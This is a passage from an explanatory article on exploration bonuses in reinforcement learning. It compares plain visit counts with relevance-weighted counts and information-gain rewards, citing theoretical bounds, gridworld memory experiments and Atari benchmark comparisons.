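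The extra factor of S applies to agents that treat every state separately. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which the rewards and the next-state probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. Its agent explores without a reward and needs about d²H⁵/ε² attempts. The paper also proves that some of these tasks require at least d²H²/ε² attempts even if the agent knows the reward from the start. In the worst case, then, knowing the reward doesn't improve how the number of attempts grows with the number of features.

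Treating each state separately is a special case, with one feature for each state and action. The corridor then has 60 features without the display and 3,000 with it. Dropping the display again reduces d² by a factor of 2,500, and knowing the reward does not reduce it further.

However, the two bounds differ by a factor of H³, which is 3,375 for attempts of 15 steps, so knowing the reward could still help in long tasks. Both bounds apply to the hardest tasks with d features, and individual tasks may be much easier for an agent that knows where to look. Someone also has to supply the features, and the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of them. Features that leave out the key, for example, can't express the reward for opening the door.

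### When the goal may change

Designers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want. Jin and colleagues give this as a reason to explore without a reward, because each revision would otherwise require new data. Ignoring the terms in H, their formulas imply that preparing for every possible reward takes about as much data as learning S separate tasks. In the corridor without its display, this preparation saves data after about 20 tasks, or after far fewer if the designer can list the tasks in advance.

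An agent that explores according to relevance may lack the data for a new goal. How much it lacks depends on whether the feature it ignored changes on its own. The corridor's display changes at every step, so the agent records plenty of display numbers even if they earn no bonus, and it can use them if a later task depends on them. The lights on a panel change only when the agent presses a button. If the bonus gave the panel no weight, the agent may never have pressed one, and it would have to explore again for a task that involves the lights.

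Plain counting is the better choice when the agent will face several tasks in the same environment and can visit most of its states. If the environment has billions of states, the agent can't visit them all, no matter how many tasks it will face, so the designer has to guess which features those tasks will share.

### The alarm environment

The clearest theoretical case against counting is the alarm example from Viteri and colleagues. Over 64 steps or more, an agent that maximises the count bonus keeps the random display on instead of inspecting the machine to find out whether the alarm will ever ring. It can't reverse this choice.

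Each observation has one of four labels, and seeing a label again earns a bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times it has occurred. After an inspection, nearly every observation is 0, so the bonuses over 64 steps add up to about 16 at most. With the display on, an agent that keeps pressing one button sees two other labels about 16 times each, as well as the zeros from the silent alarm, and collects about 23. Spreading the same number of observations over more labels gives a larger total because the first few sightings of each label earn the most.

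Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by what the agent learns about the world, and their example has no task reward. Skipping the inspection is a serious mistake if the task is to leave the building before the alarm rings, but it does no harm if the task is to open a door elsewhere. Their result shows that a count can favour variety over knowledge, but whether this hurts performance depends on the task.

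Giving the display a weight of zero wouldn't solve the problem, because the inspection's answer appears as a digit on that same display. The bonus would ignore the answer along with the noise, and both choices would earn the same amount. Counting whole histories instead of single observations doesn't help either, since every history is new and all policies earn the same bonus. A reward for information gain, which measures how much the agent's beliefs change, does favour inspection over any finite horizon. The remedy in this case is to measure learning, which fits the sense of relevance based on what the agent could still find out.

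The analysis also covers only policies that maximise the bonus perfectly. An agent that is still learning might try the inspection many times if it could restart the machine, and it would keep what it learned.

### Helpful and distracting rewards

An agent can still need an exploration bonus when rewards are frequent. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested this in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, using a grid with an invisible path. Leaving the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it until the attempt ends.

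The experiments compared the E3B and NovelD bonuses against using no bonus, under four rewards. On a grid like this one, E3B's bonus is close to a count of visits to each position within the attempt, so the results are directly relevant to plain counting. The table shows average success rates over ten runs for RetNet, one of the networks that remembered the path best.

| Reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
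|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal only | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| With a small penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| With a reward for progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| With a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 7% | 55% | 53% |

The rewards for progress and for re-entering squares were about equally frequent, but the agent learned the path only from the progress reward. With that reward, E3B made RetNet worse and NovelD made little difference. The reward for re-entering squares kept agents in familiar territory, and adding either bonus restored their success rate to roughly what it was with the sparse reward. The penalty had a similar effect to the re-entry reward, because agents learned to stay where they couldn't lose anything. NovelD's bonus averaged only 0.3 times the penalty, but it was enough to get them moving again.

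The distracting reward should especially hurt a bonus that learns relevance from rewards. The agent would learn that known squares matter, while a count-based bonus would still be higher for new ones. Malegaonkar and colleagues didn't test a bonus that learns relevance, so this is a prediction.

The benefit also depended on the agent's memory. E3B raised the success rate of a GRU, an older type of network, only from 14% to 18% with the sparse reward, and it lowered the rate of a network without memory from 6% to zero. In a task where the agent had to repeat a sequence of symbols, neither bonus made a meaningful difference, because the agent's actions didn't affect which symbols it saw. All the experiments used the same learning algorithm and tasks with a small set of discrete actions.

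A comparison in an open-world game also supports using a good task reward when one is available. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), agents trained on a reward tailored to the game explored better by most measures than agents trained to seek varied states or information. They averaged about as many achievements as adults, though that measure closely resembled their reward.

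### What the Atari comparisons show

Bellemare and colleagues saw the most dramatic gains from pseudo-counts in two Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) extended their earlier benchmark to 60 games to see whether bonuses help more widely. Their learning agent, Rainbow, explored either by occasionally acting at random or with one of four bonuses: two kinds of pseudo-count, the curiosity module and random network distillation.

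The benefit was again mostly in Montezuma's Revenge. On six other hard games, agents with a bonus did about as well as those without one, and on Gravitar they did clearly worse. Across all 60 games, the improvements and losses roughly cancelled out.

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether the choice of tuning games or too little training could explain the bonuses' poor results. Researchers usually tune bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which might make agents explore too much in other games. Tuning them on five other games improved scores on some of those games but not on easy games outside the set. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million also gave agents with a bonus no advantage on the hard games.

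A likely explanation is that these games are no longer so hard to explore. Researchers classified them as hard because an older agent, DQN, did poorly when it explored at random. Rainbow learns more from the rewards it happens to find, so it needs a bonus less.

Later results are more favourable to bonuses. *RLeXplore* (2024) reports that carefully tuned bonuses helped on most of five Atari games, averaged over three runs, but lowered scores on Gravitar. The earlier study by Ali Taïga and colleagues agrees on Gravitar and Montezuma's Revenge, and in part on Seaquest, where one of its pseudo-counts more than doubled the improvement measure relative to random exploration. The two studies disagree on Venture and Private Eye, possibly because of the learning algorithm or the tuning.

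In *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023), an agent with a bonus called RECODE scored above human level on all eight Atari games in a set chosen because they are hard to explore. RECODE groups similar states in a learned feature space and keeps a long-term record of the groups. Its success suggests that counting can work well in large environments without using reward to define relevance, provided the features are good. The result doesn't show how much of the score came from the bonus, because the paper compared RECODE with other bonuses.

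The period over which an agent counts also matters. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence that in environments such as MiniGrid, where the layout keeps changing, bonuses that reset with each attempt matter more than lifetime bonuses. A lifetime count of exact states helps little there because the agent rarely sees the same state in two attempts.

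These Atari comparisons mainly show that a designer should first check whether the agent needs a bonus at all. None of them tests a plain count against one weighted by reward.

### Conditions that favour each approach

Plain counting is the better choice in small environments or when the goals are uncertain. It needs no training, so it also avoids the risk that a learned distance will collapse. Weighting works better when an environment contains many details that a designer can safely rule out. When these conditions conflict, as in a large environment whose future tasks are unknown, giving every feature at least a small weight limits the damage from a wrong guess about which ones matter.

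| Condition | Approach it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can visit nearly every state | Plain count | The guarantee applies, and extra visits cost less than a missing feature |
| Many features are known to be irrelevant | Weighted count | Each extra display in the corridor multiplies the number of states by 50 |
| Nobody knows which features matter | Plain count, or some weight on every feature | A feature with no weight may be the one that leads to the reward |
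| The goal may change, or many tasks share one environment | Plain count | One set of data can serve all the tasks |
| A designer can list the possible tasks | Count over the features those tasks need | The agent can ignore everything else |
| Irrelevant details keep changing, as traffic did in Freeway | Weighted count | A plain count keeps paying for new arrangements |
| Noise and useful information share a feature | Reward for information gain | A fixed weight keeps both or discards both |
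| Frequent rewards track progress on the task | No bonus, or a small one | The bonus can interfere with a reward that already guides the agent |
| Frequent rewards don't track progress | Plain count | Relevance learned from those rewards would be misleading |
| Random actions already find enough reward | No bonus | In many Atari games, bonuses gave no advantage or lowered the score |
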